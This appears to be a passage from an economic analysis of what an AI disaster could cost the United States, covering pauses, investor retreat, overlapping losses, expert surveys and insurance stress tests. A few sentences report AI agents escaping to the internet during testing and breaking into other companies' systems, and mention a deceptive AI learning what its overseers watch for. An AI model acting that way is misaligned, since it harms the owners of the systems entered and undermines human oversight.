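The cost of a delay is at least partly offset if it prevents another disaster. If companies switch off all AI for six months in year three while engineers look for a fault, and then return to their original path, the shutdown costs about $260 billion. If another disaster would cost $3.1 trillion in all, the shutdown pays for itself by making one at least 8 percentage points less likely. If another disaster would cost only $400 billion, the required reduction is 65 points, which is far less plausible.

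A narrower stop is easier to justify. If the dangerous uses account for a tenth of AI's gain, halting only those would cost $26 billion. That would be worth it if it made the $3.1 trillion disaster even 1 percentage point less likely, or the $400 billion disaster at least 6.5 points less likely. But in the first weeks, regulators might not know which uses were dangerous.

The nuclear studies disagree about how much a long delay saves. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that the German phase-out makes sense only if one greatly overestimates the risk or cost of a nuclear accident. Makarin and colleagues say they cannot measure the safety benefit of building fewer reactors, because meltdowns are rare and vary so much in severity.

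They also find that democracies built so few new nuclear plants after Chernobyl that they kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates, and those plants were more likely to have accidents. A ban on new AI models could also raise the risk of accidents if companies kept using older models with known faults. The ban would do less harm if developers could still repair the models already in use.

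The nuclear industry made its largest safety improvements without shutting down. After Three Mile Island, American operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants and share incident records, and their mutual insurer rewarded good results with lower premiums. Trout and colleagues report that serious incidents then fell sharply. After Chernobyl, engineers corrected design faults in the other reactors of the same type. A short pause might give AI developers time to do similar work, but a ten-year freeze would remove much of their reason to do it.

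### Switching and restarting

Companies that lose trust in one AI model may buy another. If half of American companies used the faulty model and replaced it within three months, the economy would lose far less than in any of the two-year cases. The loss could be close to zero for companies that already had a second supplier. Switching works less well if the fault is in something many models share, or if customers distrust all AI equally.

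The cost of slower adoption also differs by country. If American companies replaced a domestic model with a foreign one, they would keep most of the productivity gain, but the foreign developer would earn the profit. If US regulators banned AI for a kind of work that other countries still allowed, some of that work might move abroad, and the United States would then lose more than the world as a whole. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because companies can download some capable models and run them on their own computers.

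Software is much easier to restart than a reactor programme. Even in China, where construction is quick, recent reactors took four to six years to build, according to Makarin and colleagues. A country that stops building reactors also loses experienced engineers and suppliers. A company can restore access to an AI model in a day, though it may need months to retrain staff and rebuild its procedures. Trout and colleagues estimate that a full cycle of building, using and learning from a system takes about eight months for AI agents, compared with roughly 50 years for nuclear plants.

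A ten-year freeze therefore seems much less likely for AI than it was for nuclear power, unless governments impose one. A pause of a few months to two years, limited to some companies or uses, is easier to imagine. On the IMF's high estimate, such a pause would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, or $1.6 trillion at the extreme.

Data centres are the part of the AI industry that most resembles nuclear power. They need a lot of money and electricity, and developers plan them years ahead. If investors stopped funding them after a disaster, companies that wanted to use AI again might not find enough computing power.

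## What would an investor retreat cost?

If investors sold AI shares and stopped funding data centres after a disaster, the United States might lose $1 trillion to $1.7 trillion of output over the next three to five years. This range extends a Bloomberg scenario in which American share prices fall by a fifth. Prices could also fall that far without a disaster, so the disaster may have caused only part of the loss.

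### How much depends on AI investment

Spending on AI helped keep the world economy growing in 2026. The IMF expected world growth of 3.1 percent because strong AI investment was offsetting a war in the Middle East that had kept oil above $100 a barrel (Lawder, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, 2026). In December the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, raised its forecast to 3.2 percent, citing the AI boom in trade and investment as one reason (The News International, *OECD flags two major threats to the world's economy*, 2026).

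Trout and colleagues call the American economy a "highly leveraged bet" on AI. They say AI capital spending accounted for over 1 percent of GDP growth in 2025, presumably meaning a percentage point, or nearly half of that year's growth. They also cite a projection that technology companies will spend about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure, more than the entire Apollo programme cost in today's money. That projection is already out of date, since Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft announced plans in February 2026 to spend about $650 billion that year.

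Investment adds to growth only when it rises. If companies spend $400 billion this year and $400 billion next year, their investment contributes nothing to next year's growth, even though they haven't cut spending. According to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026), the IMF's October forecast already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate. The baseline therefore includes a gentle slowdown, and only a sharper one would count as a loss.

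The stock market depends on AI even more heavily. According to Trout and colleagues, the leading AI companies have produced about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since ChatGPT launched in 2022. Their share of the index's value is smaller, with seven big technology companies making up about a third of it at the end of 2025. If those seven companies lost half their value and all other shares held steady, the index would fall by about 17 percent.

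Companies first paid for most of the building out of their profits, but they increasingly borrow. The IMF warns that this debt could amplify shocks if the returns don't come or credit tightens (quoted in The Nightly's *AI bubble or boom on the radar for economists*). Some of the borrowing happens outside the technology companies' own accounts. In October 2025, for example, Meta moved a Louisiana data centre project, worth about $27 billion and financed mostly with debt, into a joint venture with the fund manager Blue Owl.

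The OECD also worries about *circular financing*, in which AI companies invest in, lend to and buy from one another. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a model developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything yet. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses its investment and a customer.

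Developers have also committed to spending money they have not yet earned. Anthropic's filing in November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. The burden is lighter than this ratio suggests, because the payments fall due over many years and quarterly revenue had grown from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But Anthropic can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing or investors keep funding it, and its suppliers are building on the assumption that it will pay.

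### From share prices to output

A fall in share prices does not in itself reduce production, but output falls later if households spend less, companies cancel investment, or lenders cut back. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of market value on one day in January 2025, but TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips, could produce as many the next day as the day before.

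Take households first. The AI boom had already fuelled their wealth by January 2026, according to the IMF forecast in The Express Tribune's *IMF forecasts 2026 global GDP growth at 3.3%*. Suppose that American households now lose $10 trillion on their shares, and that for each dollar lost they spend three cents less a year:

$10 trillion × 0.03 = $300 billion a year

The lost spending would be about $300 billion a year, or 1 percent of a $30 trillion economy. It would last only one year if share prices recovered by then, but would total $1.5 trillion over five years if they never recovered.

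The three-cent figure is a reasonable guess. In *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021), the economists Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek compared parts of the United States where people own many shares with parts where they own few, and estimated the effect at 3.2 cents a year. The effect is small partly because the richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares and can lose a lot of money without changing how they live.

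American GDP could fall by more or less than the $300 billion in lost spending. Some of that money would have gone on foreign goods, which makes the loss smaller. But shops and restaurants that sell less also cut jobs, and their former staff then spend less, which makes it larger.

The $10 trillion itself does not belong in the total, because share prices only reflect the value of future profits. Adding it to the $1.5 trillion of lost spending would give $11.5 trillion, nearly eight times the correct figure.

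Cancelled investment reduces GDP more directly, but imports soften the effect, because they are subtracted from GDP:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Suppose a company cancels a $10 billion data centre for which it would have imported $6 billion of chips and other equipment. Investment falls by $10 billion, imports fall by $6 billion, and American GDP falls by $4 billion. With the same import share, GDP would fall by about $260 billion if the four companies cancelled the $650 billion of spending they planned for 2026. The 60 percent import share is invented and may be too high, because part of the price of an Nvidia chip is Nvidia's margin, which counts as American output.

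The rest of the loss would fall on the countries that make the equipment, above all Taiwan and South Korea. Kurtenbach reports that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of the world's net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment. Exporters would therefore have few other customers.

Credit could worsen the damage from a fall in prices. Many borrowers use their chips as *collateral*, property that the lender can take if they don't pay, and chips lose value quickly. The computing power that a dollar buys in leading AI chips grows by 49 percent a year, according to OECD figures cited in *全球经济面临哪些AI风险* (冯, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. If second-hand prices fall to match, chips that cost $100 million are worth about $67 million after one year and $45 million after two. A lender who advanced $70 million against them is no longer fully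 covered after a year, unless the borrower has repaid some of the loan.

That happens in a good year. After a disaster, few people would want to buy used AI chips, and a company that had expected to refinance its loan might have to sell its chips anyway. The OECD points out that falling values weaken heavily indebted firms most and high interest rates make this worse.

Banks might also lend less to companies that have nothing to do with AI. The OECD cites evidence that cyberattacks on banks have led some depositors to withdraw their money and some banks to cut their lending, but it considers it unsettled whether AI incidents would have the same effect. Trout and colleagues note that even an insurer with no AI policies would lose money on its investments, possibly just as other insurers were paying AI claims.

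### What the published scenarios predict

Official bodies have warned about an AI correction for more than a year, but few have quantified it. The table lists the main estimates by date.

| Estimate | What goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gopinath, October 2025 | Shares fall as far as after 2000, costing US households $20 trillion | US growth 2 percentage points lower, before counting cancelled investment |
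| IMF, January 2026 | A moderate fall in AI shares and tighter credit | World growth 0.4 points lower |
| OECD, December 2026 | Energy stays expensive, shares fall further and investors demand higher returns for risk | World growth about 0.7 points lower in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028 |
| Bloomberg, December 2026 | US shares fall 20 percent, credit tightens and data-centre investment pauses | World GDP 1.3 percent lower in the first year; US growth close to zero |

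Gita Gopinath, who had recently left as the IMF's second-in-command, estimated in The Economist that the fall in shares would cut consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points. In a $30 trillion economy where consumers account for about two-thirds of spending, that is roughly $0.7 trillion, or three and a half cents for each dollar of lost wealth. She therefore assumed a household response close to the one in the example above, and her result is larger because the fall in wealth is twice as big.

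The OECD's figures look milder than Bloomberg's, but they accumulate. If growth is 0.7 percentage points lower in one year and 0.6 points lower in the next, output ends the second year about 1.3 percent below its baseline. World GDP is roughly $123 trillion, judging by Bloomberg's figures, so the loss would be about $0.9 trillion in 2027 and $1.6 trillion in 2028. Expensive energy causes part of this loss, and the published result does not separate that part from the effect of the fall in shares. The IMF is no more specific about that effect. Its October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives detailed results for a scenario about commodity and bond markets. Athanasios Vamvakidis, a deputy director at the fund, named an AI-related fall in shares as one of several risks.

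Bloomberg's scenario is the most useful here because it includes all three ways falling prices reduce output. Its analyst Ana Galvao puts the loss to the world at about $1.6 trillion in the first year, and more if the banks get into trouble. She gives no dollar figure for the United States. The IMF expects the American economy to grow by 2.3 percent in 2027, so if growth fell to zero, output would be about $0.7 trillion below its baseline. The total loss would be about $1.0 trillion if that gap closed steadily over three years, and about $1.7 trillion if it took five.

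Losses would reach $3 trillion in five years only if output stayed about 2 percent below its baseline the whole time. The collapse of internet shares after 2000 did less harm than that. The S&P 500 lost almost half its value between March 2000 and October 2002, yet the economy went through only a mild recession. However, households have far more money in shares now, and the Federal Reserve helped in 2001 by repeatedly cutting interest rates.

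Central banks and governments might not be able to cushion a crash this time. The IMF expects world inflation of 4.7 percent in 2026 and 4.1 percent in 2027, and central banks hesitate to cut rates when prices are rising that fast. Governments have also used up much of their room to borrow, which the OECD describes as depleted financial buffers. A crash would lower inflation by reducing demand, so central banks would probably cut rates eventually, but they might do so late.

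### Would an accident set off the fall?

Trout and colleagues list a catastrophic AI failure among the possible triggers of a market crash, along with new regulation and disappointing returns. The official warnings are mostly about returns. The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* describes how investors might come to expect lower profits from AI, or decide that competition will keep AI companies from charging much, even if AI makes the economy more productive.

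The OECD modelled AI accidents separately from its scenario for a fall in share prices, which does not begin with an accident. It put the loss from a single serious AI failure in the United States at $11 billion to $85 billion, with cases ranging from a fault in AI built into commercial software to an AI-driven attack on critical infrastructure. The top of that range is not far below the $100 billion in the claim by Trout and colleagues, but the OECD calls the indirect effects more uncertain.

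The AI incidents of 2026 did not end the boom. The OECD raised its growth forecasts in the same report that described AI agents getting onto the internet while developers were testing them and entering other companies' systems without permission. This is weak evidence about a catastrophe, because those incidents did little damage. Share prices also had little chance to react directly, because OpenAI, whose test model broke into Hugging Face in July, was not publicly traded.

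Two cases show how investors react when a company makes a mistake. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a wrong answer about a telescope. Investors feared that Microsoft was ahead in AI. In July 2024, CrowdStrike's shares fell by 11 percent on the day its update crashed computers around the world, and by more than a third within about two weeks, but they had recovered about half a year later. The S&P 500 fell by less than 1 percent on the day of the outage, so investors evidently blamed CrowdStrike and not software in general.

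The largest one-day loss for an AI company followed the release of a new model, not an accident. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that seemed to match the best American ones while using much less computing power. Cheaper AI would hurt Nvidia's shareholders but benefit nearly everyone who uses AI, so the fall in Nvidia's share price did not measure a loss to the economy. The shares reached a new high within six months.

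In other industries, an accident at one company has sometimes lowered share prices across the whole industry. Economists test for this with an *event study*, which compares a share's movement after an event with the movement expected given the rest of the market. Robert Ferstl, Sebastian Utz and Maximilian Wimmer (2012) did one on the Fukushima accident. Shares in Japanese nuclear utilities fell abnormally for weeks. French and German utilities were also affected in the first week, but there was no clear effect on American ones. Investors seem to have predicted which governments would turn against nuclear power, and they were right about Germany.

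Plane crashes have a wider but shorter effect. Guy Kaplanski and Haim Levy, in *Sentiment and Stock Prices* (2010), found that an aviation disaster took more than $60 billion off the American stock market on average, though the real economic loss was no more than $1 billion. Prices began to recover within days. The market loss was more than 60 times the real one, a higher ratio than in the AI claim, but output would hardly have changed. A $10 trillion fall in wealth that lasted two weeks would reduce household spending by only about $12 billion, even if people reacted at once.

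The S&P 500 fell by almost 12 percent in the first week of trading after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but was back at its old level by mid-October. American Airlines and United lost about two-fifths of their value on the first day of trading, and their troubles lasted for years because passengers stayed away.

An AI disaster would therefore have to change what investors expect governments and customers to do over several years. An accident investors could blame on one developer would probably hurt that developer and help its rivals. They would have more reason to sell shares across the industry if the fault lay in something all the leading models share, or if Congress began to discuss a ban. A wider fall is more likely than in aviation because AI companies share debts and contracts, so one large developer's failure would leave others with unpaid bills and half-empty data centres.

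### How much of the loss belongs to the accident?

Suppose an AI disaster does set off a crash, and the crash costs $1 trillion of output. If share prices were already too high, some or all of that loss would have come anyway. The part that belongs to the accident is:

loss with the accident − expected loss without it

The answer depends heavily on what would otherwise have happened. The next table discounts later losses by 3 percent a year.

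| What would have happened without the accident | Loss that belongs to the accident |
|---|---|
| No crash | $1 trillion |
| A 40 percent chance of the same crash at about the same time | $600 billion |
| The same crash two years later | $57 billion |
| A crash half as large again, two years later | None; the accident saves about $414 billion |

The last case is plausible. Two more years of a mistaken boom would mean more borrowing and more unneeded buildings, so ending it early could cost less.

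Counting losses over a fixed period can hide this. If the same crash would have come in year six without the accident, a five-year estimate attributes the full $1 trillion to the accident because it leaves out the later loss that the accident replaced. The GDP-at-risk measure that Trout and colleagues use has this weakness.

In late 2026 there were good reasons to think that prices might fall even without an accident. A year earlier, the OECD's *Global economy proves resilient but remains fragile* (2025) had called asset prices stretched and warned that disappointing returns on AI could bring them down. Galvao told Yicai that the risk of a sharp reversal was growing because shares had slipped, credit was tighter and more people were opposing new data centres. The IMF, however, thought shares were less overvalued than before the crash of 2000, because AI companies were earning much more than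 the internet companies had.

Even a sound boom could end if investors stopped trusting it. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and will earn $1.2 billion a year after running costs. If the owner can borrow at 8 percent, interest is $0.8 billion a year and the project makes money. If frightened lenders want 13 percent after an accident, interest is $1.3 billion and the owner cancels the project, even though customers want as much computing as before. Lenders might ask for 13 percent only because they expect other lenders to pull back. A developer that relies on new money every year could then fail just because everyone expected it to, as a healthy bank can in a run, and all of these losses would count as costs of the accident.

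Companies with plenty of cash could limit the damage by buying what others had to sell. After the crash of 2000, bankrupt telephone companies left behind a huge amount of unused fibre-optic cable, and later owners used it to carry much of the internet's growth. Chips would hold their value less well. At the rate of improvement the OECD reports, chips left idle for two years would lose more than half their value.

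Sales figures would give some evidence of whether a disaster caused the crash that followed it or the boom was already ending. If customers kept paying for AI while developers could not raise money, the crash would be mainly due to investors' fear, and the disaster would deserve most of the blame. If sales had been falling short of forecasts for months before the disaster, the boom was probably ending already.

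## How can the losses be combined and given probabilities?

The largest estimates for insurance withdrawal ($0.6 trillion), slower adoption ($2.3 trillion) and investor retreat ($1.7 trillion) add up to $4.6 trillion, which is too high because it counts some lost output more than once. With that overlap removed, a disaster that does $100 billion of damage might cost the United States between $140 billion and $2.5 trillion in all. The chance of such a disaster is much harder to estimate than its cost.

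### Where the losses overlap

A lack of insurance reduces output mainly by slowing adoption, so the estimates for insurance withdrawal and slower adoption count much of the same loss. CSIS warns that a lack of cover might be a much greater barrier to adoption for AI than it was in cyber security, where insurers took about 20 years to build a market.

Slow adoption and investor retreat cause each other. When customers stop using AI, developers earn less and their shares fall. Lenders then charge more, developers cancel data centres, and some developers fail. Their customers lose a supplier and the remaining computing power costs more, which slows adoption again. Falling share prices also reduce insurers' capital, so insurers sell less cover and more firms have to do without AI.

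These loops make a long pause or a deep crash more likely, but they don't need separate entries because the figures already include the cost of both outcomes. The adoption estimates assume a pause of a certain length, and the Bloomberg scenario behind the investor estimates assumes a fall in share prices, regardless of what causes either.

The estimates also overlap because a firm can't lose the same sale twice. Suppose AI would have let a carmaker build and sell 102 cars a day instead of 100. After a disaster, it gives up AI just as a financial crash cuts demand to 97. Giving up AI would reduce sales by 2 cars a day on its own, and weak demand would reduce them by 5. Together they still reduce sales by 5, because the 2 extra cars wouldn't have found buyers anyway. The overlap is only partial, because the lack of AI will limit sales once demand recovers.

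### Three estimates for $100 billion of damage

The next table combines US losses over the five years after a disaster, measured against an economy in which AI keeps raising output.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct damage | $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Disruption that spreads to other firms | $30 billion | $75 billion | $120 billion |
| AI's gain to GDP after ten years | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
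| Share of that gain that stops | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Length of the stop | Six months, then firms catch up | One year, and firms stay a year behind | Two years, and firms stay two years behind |
| Loss from slower adoption | $9 billion | $206 billion | $1,156 billion |
| Loss from investor retreat | None | $600 billion | $1,700 billion |
| Overlap to subtract | None | $103 billion | $578 billion |
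| **Total loss** | **$139 billion** | **$878 billion** | **$2,498 billion** |
| **Loss multiple** | **1.4** | **8.8** | **25** |

The range for losses from spreading disruption is based on the September 11 attacks. Stoppages that cost the displaced firms $12 billion led to $14 billion of losses elsewhere, and total direct damage was $48.5 billion. If an AI disaster caused the same mix of damage, losses elsewhere would be about $30 billion. If all its direct damage came from stoppages, they would be about $120 billion. The middle case is halfway between these two figures.

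The economic gain from AI ranges from the low to the high scenario in the IMF working paper. The disaster happens at the start of the third year, as in the earlier delay example, where a complete two-year stop cost $1.6 trillion over the first five years. The share of AI use that stops and the length of the stop are guesses.

In the low case, investors blame one developer and the wider market does not crash. The middle case uses the earlier example of a $1 trillion crash that had a 40 percent chance of happening without the accident, so the accident accounts for $600 billion of the loss. In the high case, the crash costs $1.7 trillion and the accident causes all of it.

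Insurance withdrawal has no line of its own because it is one of the reasons firms stop using AI. The low case assumes that most insurers keep selling cover. If none of the $140 billion estimated earlier for a fourteen-month gap in cover overlapped with the losses from slower adoption, the middle total would rise to about $1.0 trillion.

The overlap between the losses from slower adoption and investor retreat is half of the smaller loss. This too is a guess, but the true overlap must be between zero and the whole of the smaller loss.

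Changing one assumption at a time in the middle case shows which matters most:

| Assumption changed | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from investor retreat | $380 billion | $1,980 billion |
| Overlap (all or none of the smaller loss) | $780 billion | $980 billion |
| Length of the stop | $800 billion | $970 billion |
| Share of AI's gain that stops | $820 billion | $980 billion |
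| AI's gain to GDP | $830 billion | $930 billion |
| Spreading disruption | $830 billion | $920 billion |

In the middle case, investor retreat changes the total by $1.6 trillion, and no other factor changes it by much more than $200 billion. Without a crash, the middle case has a multiple of 3.8, slightly below those in the Lloyd's blackout study. Adoption matters more in the high case. If all companies stopped using AI for two years, rather than only those accounting for half of the gain, the total would rise from $2.5 trillion to $3.4 trillion.

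### How the multiples compare with real events

| Event | Direct damage | Loss multiple |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, United States | More than $10 trillion | Just under 2 |
| September 11, 2001, United States | $48.5 billion in 2006 dollars | 1.5 to 3.0 |
| Financial crisis of 2007–2008, world | $250 billion | About 20 |
| AI disaster, low, middle and high cases | $100 billion | 1.4, 8.8 and 25 |
| AI disaster that costs $3 trillion of output | $100 billion | 31 |

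Only the financial crisis comes near the multiple required for the AI claim to hold. *The Crisis* (Blanchard, 2009) compares losses of about $250 billion on American subprime mortgages (loans to risky borrowers) with an expected loss of about $4.7 trillion in world output by 2015.

That comparison is rough because the $250 billion was an early estimate, from October 2007, and measured a fall in the value of loans, not destroyed property. By April 2009 the IMF put losses on American loans and securities at $2.7 trillion. Using that figure as the direct damage would cut the multiple to below 3, although the recession had caused many of the later losses. Ruffle and colleagues put the cost of the crisis at $20 trillion, which would raise the multiple to about 80 if the direct damage were still taken as $250 billion.

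The crisis grew so large because many firms had promised far more than they could pay. At the end of 2006, for example, specialist bond insurers had $34 billion of capital behind insurance on more than $3 trillion of assets (IMF 2009). Claims on little more than 1 percent of that amount would have used up their capital. Banks also had little capital relative to their loans. A bank that must hold $10 of capital for every $100 of loans has to cut its lending by $10 for each dollar of capital it loses and can't replace. An AI crash could multiply losses to a similar degree if lenders with equally thin capital held much of the industry's debt.

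The economics blog Baseline Scenario (2008) calculated that a 25 percent fall in house prices would cost American owners $5.75 trillion but reduce their spending by only $60 billion to $180 billion. Such simple arithmetic gave little warning of the 2008 financial crisis. The earlier estimate of household spending after a fall in AI shares uses the same method, and the high case doesn't include a general banking crisis, so losses could exceed it.

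### Working backwards from $3 trillion

Banks and insurers use *reverse stress tests* to find out what could ruin them, starting with the failure and looking for events that would cause it. An insurer, for example, might ask which AI accident would use up its capital. Analysts can use the same method to test the claim of several trillion dollars in lost output.

Using the high figure for spreading disruption, there are three ways to lose $3 trillion of output in five years:

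- A crash costs $1.7 trillion, and companies with 88 percent of AI's gain stop using it for two years.
- There is no crash, and slower adoption costs $2.9 trillion. That is more than the loss from a ten-year freeze on new uses of AI.
- Companies keep using AI, and the crash costs $2.9 trillion, nearly 70 percent more than the highest estimate based on Bloomberg's scenario.

A reverse stress test can show a government what to watch, which here would be whether companies could switch suppliers and how much AI debt weak lenders hold. It doesn't show how likely any of the three routes is, and it misses any route that its model leaves out, such as a banking crisis.

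### What experts believe

Researchers have asked experts for probabilities because there are so few incidents to count. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the *Delphi method*. The experts rated 24 risks anonymously and gave reasons, read one another's answers, and could then revise their own over three rounds.

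The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than $100 billion of financial loss or more than a million deaths. The highest published figure is 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Even with practical safety measures, the experts gave every risk more than a 5 percent chance.

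These figures can't simply serve as the probability of a $100 billion disaster. At $10 million per life, a million deaths count as $10 trillion, which is a hundred times larger, yet the definition treats both losses as equally catastrophic. The definition also includes harm with no price, such as the collapse of democracy. In Saeri and colleagues' description of the scale, the level below catastrophic stops at $10 billion, leaving no obvious place for a $50 billion loss.

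The risks overlap as well. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent were the risks independent, but only 10 percent if they all described the same event. Saeri and colleagues say their results summarise beliefs, not real-world frequencies. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may also worry about it more than other experts do. Trout is one of the paper's many authors and his AIUC colleague Dattani was on the panel, though two people can't have changed the averages much.

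Another approach is to ask experts about the steps that lead to a disaster. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a version of Delphi called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts estimate, for instance, how much an AI model of a given ability would help an attacker at one stage of an attack. They give a best guess and a range, in a sequence of questions designed to reduce overconfidence.

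Smaller questions are easier to answer and to check against evidence, but errors in the answers compound when the probabilities are multiplied. If an attack has five independent steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, the whole attack has about a 3 percent chance. If each step has a 60 percent chance, the whole attack has about an 8 percent chance. The experts' ranges also cover only the listed steps, not the possibility that an attacker finds a different route.

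Experts can also estimate the cost of a disaster by comparing it with a historical one. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates a cost of $16.7 trillion for a scenario in which people shut AI systems down and decades of economic disruption follow. The figure is based on the fall in world output in the first three years of the Great Depression. The playbook calls it extremely conservative because it counts only three years of a crisis that lasts for decades. This method gives a rough size for a loss that nobody can model, but it doesn't give a probability, and the estimate depends on which historical event is chosen.

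### The Treasury's terrorism data calls

The US Treasury already makes insurers estimate the cost of disasters that have never happened. Since 2016, it has sent them a yearly *data call* that includes a fictional attack, as part of the federal terrorism insurance programme. The scenario is new each year, according to the Federal Register (2026). Insurers have had to reply since 2017, unless they earn less than $10 million from the relevant kinds of cover.

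Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe how the exercise works. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a fuel-laden cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury supplies the exact coordinates and the types of building affected. Each insurer identifies which of its policies would pay out, estimates the claims, and calculates how much it and the government would each pay. A contractor then adds up the figures and removes the insurers' names. In another scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, estimated losses totalled more than $240 billion.

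Because all the insurers price the same event, their combined replies show accumulation risk that no single insurer could see. Participation is also unusually broad, with an estimated 700 or more insurers taking part in 2017, compared with 57 firms in Lloyd's scenario exercises in 2023. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

Insurers' replies to the Treasury's data call don't include a probability, because the Treasury tells them to assume that the attack happens. The replies also leave out uninsured damage and lost output. If insurance covered 15 percent of the damage from an AI failure, as it might have after the CrowdStrike outage, a data call that found $15 billion of claims would imply $100 billion of damage. An economist would have to estimate the indirect loss separately.

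Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit want the government to run a similar exercise for AI. They expect it to calm some fears, because insurers would give little weight to far-fetched stories. They admit that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off other catastrophes, which would make it much harder to price than a bomb in one city. Insurers also rarely know what their customers use AI for. The first AI data call might mainly show how little they know, but that would still be worth a few million dollars.

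The think tank FDD (2026) objects that the terrorism programme was not built for cyber risk. The programme brought back cover that insurers had stopped selling, whereas cyber insurers are still selling policies and worry about accumulation. Most cyberattacks on companies would not count as terrorism, and neither would an AI accident. This is a good argument against simply extending the terrorism backstop to AI, but a weaker one against a data call, because the Treasury could ask insurers about an accident without promising to pay for one.

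### Dark Speculation

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a process that would add the missing probabilities. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. The aim is to move events from the last group into the second before they happen. Each round has five steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed story about a catastrophe, including who acts, in what order, and with what result.
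2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the real and imagined risks into one estimate and publishes it with the story.
5. The agency writes a new story and begins again.

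A useful story includes a point where a different decision would have prevented the loss. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist makes a nerve agent with help from AI and releases it on the New York subway. An AI company that noticed the terrorist's questions could have alerted the security services. A story can therefore suggest a safety measure even if the underwriters' figures are poor.

The loss distribution comes from a standard insurance model called a *compound Poisson process*. Disasters of each kind arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and cost ξ on average. The expected loss is:

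expected yearly loss = λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + λ₃ξ₃ + …

Suppose the underwriters have priced three stories (with invented figures):

| Story | Rate | Cost | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage at an AI provider | Once in 50 years | $10 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Attack on infrastructure | Once in 200 years | $100 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Pandemic | Once in 1,000 years | $1 trillion | $1.0 billion |

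The expected loss is $1.7 billion a year, and the rarest event accounts for more than half of it. The table also gives a rough distribution. In any year there is about a 2.6 percent chance of a disaster costing at least $10 billion, a 0.6 percent chance of at least $100 billion, and a 0.1 percent chance of $1 trillion. More scenarios, with a range of costs for each, would turn these three points into a smooth curve.

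Carpenter and colleagues prove their results mathematically and run no simulations. They compare the process with the work of an analyst who studies past events and notices each imagined risk only with probability π. That analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π)λξ for each risk. An analyst with a 20 percent chance of noticing the pandemic would on average miss $0.8 billion of the $1.7 billion. Such an analyst would also understate how much losses vary from year to year. Writing stories helps most in the early rounds, and helps less if ordinary analysts get better at imagining disasters without help.

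The first result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The proof uses the underwriters' estimate as the standard, and their errors about costs are assumed to cancel out on average. But if the pandemic's true rate were once in 10,000 years, its expected loss would be $0.1 billion a year. The analyst who counted only $0.2 billion would then be closer to the truth than the underwriters, who counted $1.0 billion.

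Carpenter and colleagues consider that fear could distort estimates. They keep the people who write the stories apart from the underwriters, so that the underwriters can be sceptical of a frightening one. This works only if the underwriters' judgement improves as the stories become more extreme, and there has been no AI catastrophe to check that judgement against.

The model also assumes that disasters occur independently, although the discovery of one weakness may lead to a series of attacks. It works only if the average loss is finite, which may not be true of AI disasters. Carpenter and colleagues add that a deceptive AI system might learn from published stories what its overseers are watching for, and that some of these stories should therefore stay secret.

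### Heavy tails

Losses have a *heavy tail* if rare, enormous events account for much of the expected total. A common way to describe them is the *Pareto distribution*. If every disaster costs at least $1 billion, the chance that one costs more than x billion dollars is:

chance of exceeding x = x^−α

The exponent α controls how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. When α is above 1, the average loss is α ÷ (α − 1) billion dollars.

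| Exponent | Average loss | Chance of exceeding $100 billion | Share of expected loss from events above $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $3 billion | 0.10% | 10% |
| 1.1 | $11 billion | 0.63% | 63% |
| 1.0 or less | Infinite | 1% or more | No meaningful share |

The average loss nearly quadruples as the exponent falls from 1.5 to 1.1. At 1.1, half of the expected loss comes from disasters that cost more than $1 trillion. Real losses are finite because there is only so much to destroy, but at an exponent of 1 the average depends on where the analyst sets the limit. It is $6.9 billion if no disaster can cost more than $1 trillion, and $11.5 billion if the limit is $100 trillion.

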